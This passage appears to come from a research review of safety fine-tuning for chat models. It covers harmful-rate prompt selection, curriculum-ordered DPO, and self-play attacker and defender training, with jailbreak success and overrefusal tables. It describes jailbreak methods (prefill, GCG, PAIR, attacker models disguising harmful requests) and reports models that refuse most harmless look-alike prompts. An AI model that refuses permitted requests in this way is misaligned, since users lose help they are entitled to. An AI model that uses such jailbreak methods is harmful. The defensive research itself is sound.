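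On Mistral 7B, reweighting reduced CAT's average ASR from 10.0% to between 5.6% and 5.8%, depending on how the method adjusted λ. For CAPO, recomputing λ at every step reduced ASR from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama 3 8B, one version reduced ASR to 0%, but the model answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. The other version lowered ASR from 6.3% to 4.5% and kept usefulness close to CAT's.

Zhang and colleagues tested their reweighted chat models on only 40 harmful requests, both directly and with human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. An attacker like Shah and colleagues', trained against the reweighted models, would be a harder test. AutoAttack had already shown that GAIRAT and MAIL, which reweight examples for image classifiers, were less robust than they had seemed.

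## Fine-tuning on the prompts that most often jailbreak the model

A trainer can leave out easy examples instead of giving hard ones more weight. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, on the prompts that most often drew harmful answers from them. Their method scores each prompt once, before training starts, and uses the scores to select prompts without changing the strength of any attack.

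### The harmful rate

The prompts come from WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests hidden inside role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. For each prompt p, Gupta and colleagues sampled K = 64 answers from the model they were about to train. Three safety classifiers judged every answer, and an answer counted as harmful if at least two of them marked it as harmful. The harmful rate is

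$$\text{hr}(p)=\frac{\text{number of harmful answers to } p}{K}$$

Suppose the model gives 64 answers to a prompt. All three classifiers mark 12 of them as harmful, two classifiers mark another 4, and only one marks a further 5. The last 5 don't count as harmful, so the harmful rate is (12 + 4)/64 = 0.25. Fine-tuning then trains the model to respond to this prompt with one of the other 48 answers, picked at random.

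Fine-tuning excludes prompts with a harmful rate of 0 or 1, because a rate of 0 leaves no failure to correct and a rate of 1 leaves no safe answer to use as a target. Of 5,000 prompts tried on the 8B model, 2,607 never produced a harmful answer and 5 always did, which left 2,388.

Most of the remaining prompts draw harmful answers only occasionally. Nearly a third have a harmful rate below 5%, and a prompt needs only 6 harmful answers out of 64 to rank in the hardest half. Chance therefore affects the ranking. A prompt with a true harmful rate of 10% would fall below that cutoff more than a third of the time.

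### The training arms

On the 8B model, the arms were as follows:

- The hardest-half arm used the 1,194 prompts with the highest harmful rates, starting with the highest.
- The random-half arm used 1,194 prompts drawn at random from the same pool.
- The control arm used the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, with the model's own answers as targets.
- Two mixed arms alternated the hardest or the random prompts with an equal number of harmless "look-alikes", which have the framing of a jailbreak but ask for nothing dangerous.

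Each harmful prompt has the same target answer in every arm that uses it. If each arm had drawn its own targets, one might have learned from curt refusals and another from longer, more helpful answers, and this difference alone could have changed how often the models refused. The two mixed arms also share the same look-alikes in the same positions. The hardest and random arms train on equal numbers of prompts and depend on the same scoring, which took 320,000 sampled answers for each model.

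The comparison still mixes selection with ordering, because the hardest-half arm sees its prompts in descending order of difficulty and the random-half arm doesn't. Safe answers can also be either refusals or harmless attempts at the task, and hard prompts may tend to have more of one kind. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many targets were of each kind.

The arms are also more alike than they sound. A random half of the pool contains about half of the hardest prompts, so each arm shares roughly 600 of its 1,194 prompts with the other. Judging from the published distribution, the average harmful rate is about 38% in the hardest half and 21% in the random half.

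### Results on the 8B model

The tests use held-out WildJailbreak prompts, the similar WildGuardMix dataset, and ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests. The first three columns of results give the attack success rate (ASR), and the last three give the share of harmless prompts the model refused.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | ASR, ClearHarm | Refused, WildJailbreak look-alikes | Refused, WildGuardMix look-alikes | Refused, ordinary prompts |
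|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Control, twice as long | 13.6% | 5.0% | 8.1% | 30.5% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
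| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

When the training data included no look-alikes (harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks), fine-tuning on either half made the model much safer but much less useful. It refused about four in five look-alikes and about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. Refusals of WildJailbreak look-alikes rose by 61 points with the hardest half but only 10 in the control arm, so most of the overrefusal came from the harmful training prompts. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which adding safety data brought diminishing gains in safety and more refusals of harmless requests.

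Mixing in look-alikes reversed much of the damage. On WildJailbreak, it cut refusals by 35 points for the hardest half and 49 points for the random half, while the attack success rate rose by 3.0 and 4.8 points, respectively.

The safety gain mostly disappeared on WildGuardMix, where the mixed arms had attack success rates of 2.9% and 4.4%, compared with 3.2% before training. These figures, from Gupta and colleagues' table, contradict their statement that the mixed arms stayed well below the original model's rate on all three safety tests. Both arms still did better than the control that trained for as long, which scored 5.0%.

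The tests are also fairly weak. The main safety test comes from the same dataset as the training prompts, and none of the tests uses GCG, PAIR or an attacker that learns. The model answers each test prompt once, choosing the most likely token at each step. Repeated sampling would probably produce harmful answers to many more prompts. In the scoring stage, the 8B model gave at least one harmful answer in 64 tries for 48% of the prompts.

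### Results on the 3B model

The smaller model had 2,488 usable prompts, so each half contained 1,244.

| Training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, WildGuardMix | ASR, ClearHarm | Refused, WildJailbreak look-alikes | Refused, WildGuardMix look-alikes | Refused, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Control | 11.8% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
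| Hardest half | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Control, twice as long | 15.7% | 8.2% | 16.6% | 15.2% | 26.8% | 3.9% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random half, mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

The pattern is the same, but with more overrefusal. Without look-alikes in the training data, fine-tuning on either the hardest half or a random half of the prompts brought ASR almost to zero, so selection made no difference to safety. With look-alikes included, the model trained on the hardest half was again safer, while the one trained on the random half again refused fewer look-alikes.

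Gupta and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has less capacity to distinguish a jailbreak from a harmless imitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers some support from much larger models. Its developers enlarged the teacher model used for safety training from 100 to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and recipe fixed. Overrefusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also dropped by 3.1%.

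The 3B control arm shows why a single training run is a weakness. Training on ordinary harmless prompts lowered WildJailbreak ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, and training for twice as long brought it back up to 15.7%. This training included no jailbreak prompts, yet both changes were larger than the 3.4-point gap between the two mixed arms. That gap has the same direction on both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but both models belong to the Llama 3 family and Gupta and colleagues used one random seed throughout.

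### Better discrimination or more caution

In the mixed arms, choosing the hardest prompts lowered ASR and raised overrefusal. A trainer could get the same kind of change from the random half by mixing in fewer look-alikes. Selection is an improvement only if it lowers overrefusal at the same ASR, or ASR at the same overrefusal rate. DAT's filtering experiment compared its arms at equal compliance for this reason, but Gupta and colleagues tested only one ratio of look-alikes.

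Interpolating between the reported results gives a rough estimate of the gain from training on the hardest half. On the 8B model, the random half gave 3.1% ASR and 78.6% refusal with no look-alikes, and 7.9% ASR and 30.0% refusal with an equal number of them. On a straight line between those two points, an ASR of 5.1% corresponds to a refusal rate of about 58%. The hardest half reached the same ASR with 49% refusal, an apparent gain of nine points. The same calculation for the 3B model gives a gain of about nine points.

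But the real curve may not be straight. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured such a curve for models that reason before answering. They trained on about 1,000 examples, varied how many were harmless, and measured refusals on XSTest.

| Harmless examples | Harmful answers, 7B | Refused, 7B | Harmful answers, 8B | Refused, 8B |
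|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 84.4% | 1.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 78.0% | 2.1% | 52.0% |
| 50 | 11.2% | 51.6% | 3.7% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 14.3% | 31.6% | 4.8% | 14.0% |
| 500 | 73.4% | 2.0% | 73.8% | 0.8% |

On the 8B model, the first few harmless examples removed most of the overrefusal with little downside. With 50 of them, the model refused 25% of safe prompts, while a straight line between the results at 0 and 100 examples would predict 38%. The 7B model's curve bent the other way, and it refused 52% instead of the predicted 45%. If the random half's curve bends as it did for the 8B reasoning model, the apparent gain from choosing hard prompts could disappear.

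Another way to compare the arms is d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

$$d'=z(1-\text{ASR})-z(\text{refusal rate on look-alikes})$$

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ rises when a model gets better at separating harmful from harmless prompts, but stays the same when the model only becomes more cautious. The table applies the formula to the WildJailbreak results.

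| Training | d′, 8B | d′, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Hardest half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random half | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Random half, mixed | 1.9 | 1.4 |

By this measure, the random half did better than the hardest half on the 8B model and about as well on the 3B model, which contradicts the straight-line estimate. The measure also suggests that no arm trained on harmful prompts separated harmful from harmless prompts better than the original model did. But it has its own assumptions, that every safe answer to a harmful prompt is a refusal and that both kinds of prompt follow bell curves of equal width. Two reasonable methods therefore give different answers on whether selecting hard prompts helps at all, though the second clearly supports mixing in look-alikes. Training the random half with several ratios of look-alikes would settle the question.

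### Why harder prompts cause more refusals

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the extra refusals may occur because training on only the hardest prompts pushes a model to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, while the easier prompts in the random half teach it a finer distinction. They add that the effect is absent when training includes no look-alikes. But even then, the 8B model trained on the hardest half refused five to six points more look-alikes than the one trained on the random half. That gap may be small only because both models already refused most look-alikes.

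The d′ values for the 8B model fit the explanation, but those for the 3B model give it almost no support. A study by In and colleagues indirectly supports the value of breadth. When they enlarged their training set from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, their 7B model's refusals of safe prompts fell from 31.6% to 2.4%, and its harmful answers fell from 14.3% to 10.4%. But the larger set contained more examples of every kind, so the result doesn't show that easy harmful prompts caused the improvement.

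Research on how refusal spreads suggests a different cause. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that refusals of harmful prompts and of similarly worded harmless ones rose together during safety training. They estimated how much an update on one prompt changes the model's next-token predictions for another. The effect was strong between these two kinds of prompt and did not weaken during training. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared gradients directly and found that those from harmful examples were closer to the gradients for refusing a harmless look-alike than to the gradients for answering it.

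Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that refusal spreads more to harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful training prompts. They removed the harmful intent from harmful training prompts but kept the rest of the wording. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet legally. They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, giving harmless data 80% of the weight in the loss. The model refused 71% of the rewritten prompts but only 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped some details.

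The hardest jailbreaks may be the ones that most resemble harmless requests. That could be why they fool the model, and training the model to refuse them would then make it refuse more harmless requests too. If so, the hardest half causes more overrefusal because of the prompts it contains, not because it lacks easy ones.

Training on the easy prompts as well as the hardest half would help distinguish the two accounts. Refusals of look-alikes should fall if the model learns a finer distinction from the easy prompts, and should stay about the same or rise if similarity is the cause. Gupta and colleagues may already have the models for this test. Their training files cover the whole pool in order of difficulty, with a checkpoint every 50 prompts, but they report results only at the halfway point, which they chose after looking at the distribution of harmful rates.

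### Choosing the harmless prompts

Gupta and colleagues selected the look-alikes much less carefully than the harmful prompts. They sampled four answers to each look-alike and kept it if the model complied at least once. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall, and about 9% of the prompts were dropped because it refused them all four times. Those prompts account for about half of all the refusals in the sample, so the filter removed many of the clearest cases of overrefusal from the data meant to correct it.

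López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, found the same kind of gap for harmful prompts. They trained Qwen3 8B to refuse political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics, using refusals the model wrote itself. With one attempt per prompt, the model failed to write an acceptable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. Repeated attempts with firmer instructions reduced this to 0.2%. A similar approach could recover compliant answers to the look-alikes that a model always refuses.

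They also added harmless prompts to training, each paired with a harmful prompt on the same topic but with a different intent. On held-out pairs, this reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful prompts fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. If we replace 1 − ASR in the formula above with the refusal rate on harmful prompts, d′ rises from 1.8 to 2.9. That is a much clearer gain in discrimination than any arm of the harmful-rate experiment achieved, although the test pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs.

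How closely the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones may also matter more than how many there are. Xue and colleagues compared training with 248 harmless prompts derived from their harmful training data to training with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The model trained with the matched prompts refused 59% of the hard subset of OR-Bench, while the one trained with ordinary instructions refused nearly all of it. On one set of harmful requests, ASR was 8.0% with the matched prompts and 1.4% with the ordinary instructions. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of matching, because the model trained with ordinary instructions also refused 96% of school maths problems, which look nothing like jailbreaks. It is still the closest available evidence for using matched prompts, since Gupta and colleagues did not test mixing ordinary harmless prompts with harmful ones.

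No published method appears to set the amount of look-alike data by how often the model refuses each prompt. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) do something similar for harmful prompts. They score each prompt by the model's average reward over several answers and favour those of moderate difficulty, because they say reinforcement learning is unstable otherwise. They take their harmless prompts from an existing dataset without selecting them by difficulty. Adding these harmless prompts lowered average overrefusal from 47.7% to 22.3% and average safety from 99.0% to 96.1%. *Peer Pressure* (2026) mixes in WildJailbreak's look-alikes at a fixed rate of 0.3.

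An attacker model can adapt the harmless prompts without scoring them in advance. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), the attacker also rewrites harmless requests to make the defender refuse them, while keeping their intent. As the defender changes, the attacker can look for new harmless requests that the defender wrongly refuses, whereas a harmful rate measured before training soon goes out of date.

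## Ordering safety preference data from easy to hard

When Gupta and colleagues trained models only on the hardest half of a set of jailbreaks, the models refused most harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks. A trainer can instead keep the whole dataset and change only the order. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained chat models on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, starting with the pairs that were easiest for the untrained model.

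This method uses a per-example rule to order the data, but it doesn't make any attack stronger. The prompts come from an existing collection of mostly harmful requests, and it doesn't optimise a suffix, rewording or perturbation during training. The model therefore sees none of the test jailbreaks during training. The experiment can show whether order matters, but not whether stronger attacks should come later in training.

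### Direct preference optimisation

The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It teaches a language model to prefer one answer over another without first training a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

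Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model (normally the starting model), and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the safe answer. The constant β controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference.

DPO weights each pair's contribution to the update by σ(−βΔ). At the start of training Δ is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the value Kumar and colleagues used, a pair whose Δ has reached 20 has a weight of 0.12, while one whose Δ has moved the wrong way, to −20, has a weight of 0.88. Ordinary DPO therefore already adapts to each example by changing its weight.

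Replacing the reference with the current model resets every Δ to zero and every weight to 0.5. The model can then move further from its starting point than it would tend to with a fixed reference.

### The difficulty score

To score a pair, Kumar and colleagues sample one answer ŷ from the starting model and compare it with the two answers in the dataset:

$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^+})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y^-})$$

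A small sentence-encoding model computes each vector e from an answer, and the cosine is higher for answers with similar content. If the model's own answer has a similarity of 0.70 to the safe answer and 0.40 to the unsafe one, the pair scores 0.30 and counts as easy. Similarities of 0.35 and 0.60 give −0.25, which makes the pair hard. The trainer computes the scores once, so the order does not change as the model learns.

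This score may not measure difficulty well. It depends on one sampled answer, and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens. The starting models also answered most harmful requests in the tests, so the score may often rate a pair "easy" because its safe answer discusses the same subject at length, and "hard" because its safe answer is a short refusal. Other methods don't need this scoring. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses the gap between the quality ratings that come with the two answers and treats pairs with smaller gaps as harder.

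### The square-root schedule

The trainer admits harder pairs gradually, using a schedule from Platanios, Stretcu and colleagues (2019), in *Competence-based Curriculum Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They reasoned that as the pool of allowed examples grows, each new one is less likely to appear in a batch, so new examples should arrive more slowly. Making the rate of arrival inversely proportional to the size of the pool gives

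$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

where c(t) is the share of examples allowed at step t of T, and c₀ is the share allowed at the start, here 1%.

Kumar and colleagues' full method, Staged-Competence, divides the sorted data into three equal parts. It trains on the easiest part first, applying the schedule within it, then makes the resulting model the new reference and moves to the next part. For Llama 3 8B, each part has 2,457 pairs. Five passes in batches of 32 take about 384 steps, which gives these pool sizes:

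| Step | Share allowed | Pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 25 |
| 4 | 10% | 252 |
| 38 | 31% | 773 |
| 96 | 50% | 1,229 |
| 192 | 71% | 1,737 |
| 288 | 87% | 2,127 |
| 384 | 100% | 2,457 |

Half the pairs are available after a quarter of the stage, but the hardest become available only as it ends. Since each batch is drawn uniformly from the available pairs, a pair at position d in the ranking (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) appears about 10(1 − d) times over five passes. Pairs in the easiest tenth appear 9.5 times on average and those in the hardest tenth only 0.5 times, so many of the hardest pairs never appear.

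Platanios and colleagues avoided most of this imbalance by ending the schedule early, at about the point where an ordinary model reached 90% of its final score, then training on all the data. Kumar and colleagues stretched the schedule over the whole stage, so their growing pool changed how often the model saw each pair as well as the order.

### Five ways to use the same pairs

Kumar and colleagues first cleaned two public datasets, because the "preferred" answer was often unsafe in one and the "rejected" answer was often safe in the other. Only 10,931 of 92,840 pairs survived. They then compared five arms on three models:

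- Random order is standard DPO.
- Fixed order runs through the pairs from easy to hard.
- The growing pool applies the square-root schedule to the whole dataset at once.
- Stages alone use the three parts with reference updates but shuffle the pairs within each part. This is an adaptation of an earlier method, Curri-DPO.
- Staged-Competence combines stages with a growing pool.

All the arms train for the same number of steps, except Staged-Competence on Yi 1.5 9B, which trains for a fifth fewer. The ordered arms also require sampling one answer per prompt for scoring. The table gives the share of harmful answers, averaged over three benchmarks of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI) and three training runs.

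| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 88.7% | 73.9% | 84.9% |
| Random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Stages alone | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The full method had the lowest rate on all nine combinations of model and benchmark. These benchmarks differ from the training data in subject as well as wording. Kinds of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts, and on those Staged-Competence reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 7.5%, a relative drop of 75%. It helped about equally with familiar kinds of harm, where harmful answers fell from 16.5% to 4.4%, a relative drop of 73%. Kumar and colleagues point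 out that the drop in percentage points was larger for the less familiar kinds.

### Order, repetition and reference updates

The fixed-order arm best isolates the effect of order, because the model sees every pair equally often and the reference never changes. It accounts for 4.2 points of the total gain of 13.6. The growing pool alone gained 9.6 points, 5.4 more than the fixed order. The difference could come from repeating easy pairs, seeing hard pairs less, or introducing hard pairs gradually. A growing pool over randomly ranked pairs would separate the effect of repetition from that of difficulty, but the experiment has no such arm.

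Adding stages to the growing pool gained another 4.0 points, and stages alone gained 4.5 over random order. Neither figure isolates the effect of the reference updates. Stages alone also impose a rough easy-to-hard order, which may explain why they did about as well as the fixed order did without reference updates. Adding stages to the growing pool also repeats the hardest third of the dataset more often, raising the average from fewer than two appearances per pair to five.

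The growing pool's advantage over stages comes entirely from Qwen. On Llama and Yi the two methods were nearly equal, and on Llama the simple fixed order beat both.

The original Curri-DPO experiments isolate the effect of updating the reference model more clearly, though they measured general answer quality instead of safety. In *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) took four rated answers to each prompt, paired the best with each of the others, and treated the pair with the widest rating gap as the easiest. The table gives results for Zephyr 7B. MT-Bench is a score out of 10, and the other two columns show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those it gave before DPO, with ties counting as half.

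| Training on the same three pairs per prompt | MT-Bench | WizardLM | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, fixed reference | 6.91 | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Easy to hard in one run, fixed reference | 7.04 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Easy to hard in stages, fixed reference | 6.94 | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Easy to hard in stages, updated reference | 7.43 | 87.1% | 87.9% |

Updating the reference model produced almost all of the gain on MT-Bench and about half of it on the other tests, but the order of the stages still mattered. When Pattnaik and colleagues reversed them when training a 13-billion-parameter model, its preference rate on WizardLM fell from 76.1% to 70.6%, slightly below the rate for ordinary DPO on the easiest pairs alone.

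Reference updates might help simply by letting the model change more. In Kumar and colleagues' runs, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times that of standard DPO, with jumps at each change of stage. They attribute the jumps to the new, harder pairs, but updating the reference also resets every pair's weight to 0.5, which could produce them too. Standard DPO with a smaller β would also let the model move further from its starting point, so comparing the two methods would show how much of the benefit depends on the stages.

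### Resistance to jailbreaks

Staged-Competence reduced ASR from 37.4% to 20.9%, averaged over five attacks. Two of the attacks use material prepared in advance. Prefill starts the model's answer with 20 tokens of a harmful response, and GCG here adds suffixes that Kumar and colleagues had optimised against the original version of each model. The other three, BEAST, PAIR and an adaptive random search for suffixes, work directly against the trained model. The last four columns below come from the published averages, rounded to whole numbers.

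| Model | All five, random order | All five, Staged-Competence | Prepared, random order | Prepared, Staged-Competence | Adapted to model, random order | Adapted to model, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.6% | 22.7% | 33% | 20% | 34% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.0% | 31.2% | 46% | 18% | 49% | 40% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 30.8% | 8.8% | 25% | 9% | 34% | 9% |

Qwen's improvement shrank from 27 points to about 10 when the attacker could adapt to the model, and the adapted attacks still succeeded 40% of the time. On Llama, the difference under PAIR was within the variation between training runs. The adapted attacks were also run on a fairly small scale, with 40 requests each and, for PAIR, ten rewrites per request.

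The effects of the two components are clearest on the prefill attack. Its average ASR across the three models was 45% with random order, 33% with the growing pool, 35% with stages and 23% with both. To resist this attack, a model must turn away from a harmful answer that has already begun. Kumar and colleagues found that their method lowered the probability of unsafe tokens throughout an answer, which they describe as deeper alignment. The suppression was 2.7 times that of standard DPO between positions 20 and 100, and about 3 times over the whole answer. The model therefore changed more at every position, not especially at later ones.

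### Other datasets and model sizes

The benefit varied greatly with the data. On a separate dataset about four times as large, Staged-Competence lowered the share of harmful answers from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. These are single runs, and the larger dataset's labels appear to be noisier.

In single runs on Qwen models, the gain was 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers 4.0% of the time in this run, compared with an average of 13.3% in the main experiment, which used slightly less training data. That difference is large enough to make the exact size of any single-run gain doubtful.

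When trained on three quarters of the data, the method beat standard DPO trained on all of it, for both Llama and Qwen. With half the data, it did so only for Llama.

### Why overrefusal stayed near zero

On XSTest's harmless questions, the models trained with Staged-Competence refused 0.3% (Llama), 0.0% (Qwen) and 1.1% (Yi), compared with 0.1%, 0.0% and 1.6% for standard DPO. General knowledge declined slightly, with MMLU scores falling by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

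These refusal rates are surprisingly low for models trained almost entirely on harmful requests. One likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues started with "abliterated" models, whose built-in tendency to refuse had been removed. The ordinary Llama 3 8B already refused many of XSTest's harmless requests in Hu and colleagues' tests, and an abliterated model would not start with that tendency.

But starting from a stripped model does not guarantee low overrefusal. Xue and colleagues also did this, and safety training still made their model refuse most of the harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. However, their test was much harder than XSTest, and they used a different training method. Kumar and colleagues' data may also include preferred answers that are safe but aren't refusals, which would teach the model to redirect requests instead of rejecting them.

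The trained models also remained fairly permissive. Llama still gave harmful answers to 20.6% of SorryBench prompts after Staged-Competence, so part of the low overrefusal may come from refusing less often overall. Both methods have overrefusal rates so close to zero on XSTest that it can't show whether ordering the data improves the trade-off. A harder test set such as OR-Bench would be more informative, as would XSTest results for the stripped models before training.

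### Models that kept their safety training

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original releases of all three models. The table gives each model's share of harmful answers from one run.

| Model | AdvBench, random order | AdvBench, Staged-Competence | SorryBench, random order | SorryBench, Staged-Competence | HEx-PHI, random order | HEx-PHI, Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
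| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The average gain falls from 13.6 points to 0.7 because standard DPO leaves little room for improvement. Jailbreaks would leave more room, but Kumar and colleagues report neither jailbreak nor XSTest results for these models. A developer who starts with an ordinary chat model therefore has little evidence that reordering the data would make the model safer, and no evidence that overrefusal would stay near zero.

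### Training on only the hardest adversarial images

Staged-Competence rarely shows the model the hardest pairs, and a study of adversarial images offers some support for limiting them. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, trained a model to answer questions about images that an image-editing model had altered to mislead it. For instance, the editing model might place a distracting object near the one in the question.

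This method selects examples instead of ordering them as Kumar and colleagues do. The model answers the question about each altered image ten times, and the image enters the training set only if three to seven answers are correct. The table compares this rule with other selections on two tests of visual perception.

| Training images | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.01% | 64.12% |
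| Unaltered images | 74.79% | 71.75% |
| All altered images | 76.47% | 70.75% |
| Easiest altered images | 76.47% | 71.00% |
| Hardest altered images | 73.11% | 69.88% |
| Medium difficulty (3–7 correct) | 77.31% | 72.00% |

Training on only the hardest images was better than no further training but worse than training on unaltered images. This is possibly because the model was trained with reinforcement learning, which compares better and worse answers to the same question, so the model learns little from an image it almost always gets wrong. The edits to some of the hardest images may also have made the question impossible to answer.

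The case for medium difficulty is weaker. Judging from the scores, VStar has 238 questions, so the medium set beat the full set by two questions and the hardest set by ten. On HRBench-4K, the medium set was only a quarter of a point better than unaltered images. The sets may also have differed in size. These tests measure whether the model sees correctly, so they don't capture excessive refusal, which a chat model can learn.

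## Attackers that are trained alongside the model

Bao and colleagues had to pick out the images of medium difficulty. A trainer can avoid this step with self-play, which rewards one model, the attacker, whenever its prompts make the other model, the defender, fail. Prompts that the defender has learned to handle stop earning rewards, so the attacker shifts to prompts that still work. This adjusts the difficulty to the defender's current weaknesses without a schedule.

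Self-play adapts the attacker to the defender as a whole. It usually gives the attacker one attempt at each request, so it doesn't set attack strength for each prompt. However, several systems add a per-example rule for retrying or replaying attacks.

### One round of training

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one language model plays both roles. A round works as follows:

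1. Draw a plain request from WildJailbreak. Half of the requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. Have the model rewrite the request as the attacker. It should make a harmful request look innocent, or a harmless one look suspicious, without changing what the request asks for.
3. Have the same model answer the rewritten prompt as the defender, without access to the attacker's reasoning.
4. Use a safety classifier to judge whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
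5. Update the model on the rewards for both roles.

The defender gains or loses one amount for the safety of its answer and another for refusing or answering appropriately. The attacker gets the opposite. If each amount is one point, the rewards are:

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
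| Harmful | Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker also gains or loses reward depending on whether it keeps the original intent. Without harmless requests, the defender could earn the maximum by refusing everything. With these rewards and an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, refusing everything earns an average of 1 point, answering everything earns 0, and a perfect defender earns 2. Answering everything earns more than refusing everything only if harmless requests make up more than two thirds of the mix.

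Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, instead train two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. They argue that the attacker's and defender's goals conflict when one model has to learn both roles. They first fine-tune the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, because an ordinary chat model often refuses to write jailbreaks. Their mix also has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 15,000 of each.

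MAGIC has no reward for keeping the original intent, and it labels each prompt by the request it came from. An attacker could therefore gain reward by softening a harmful request into a harmless one, and the defender would lose reward for answering it. This is a real risk, because an attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender kept the original intent only about 60% of the time, even with a reward for doing so.

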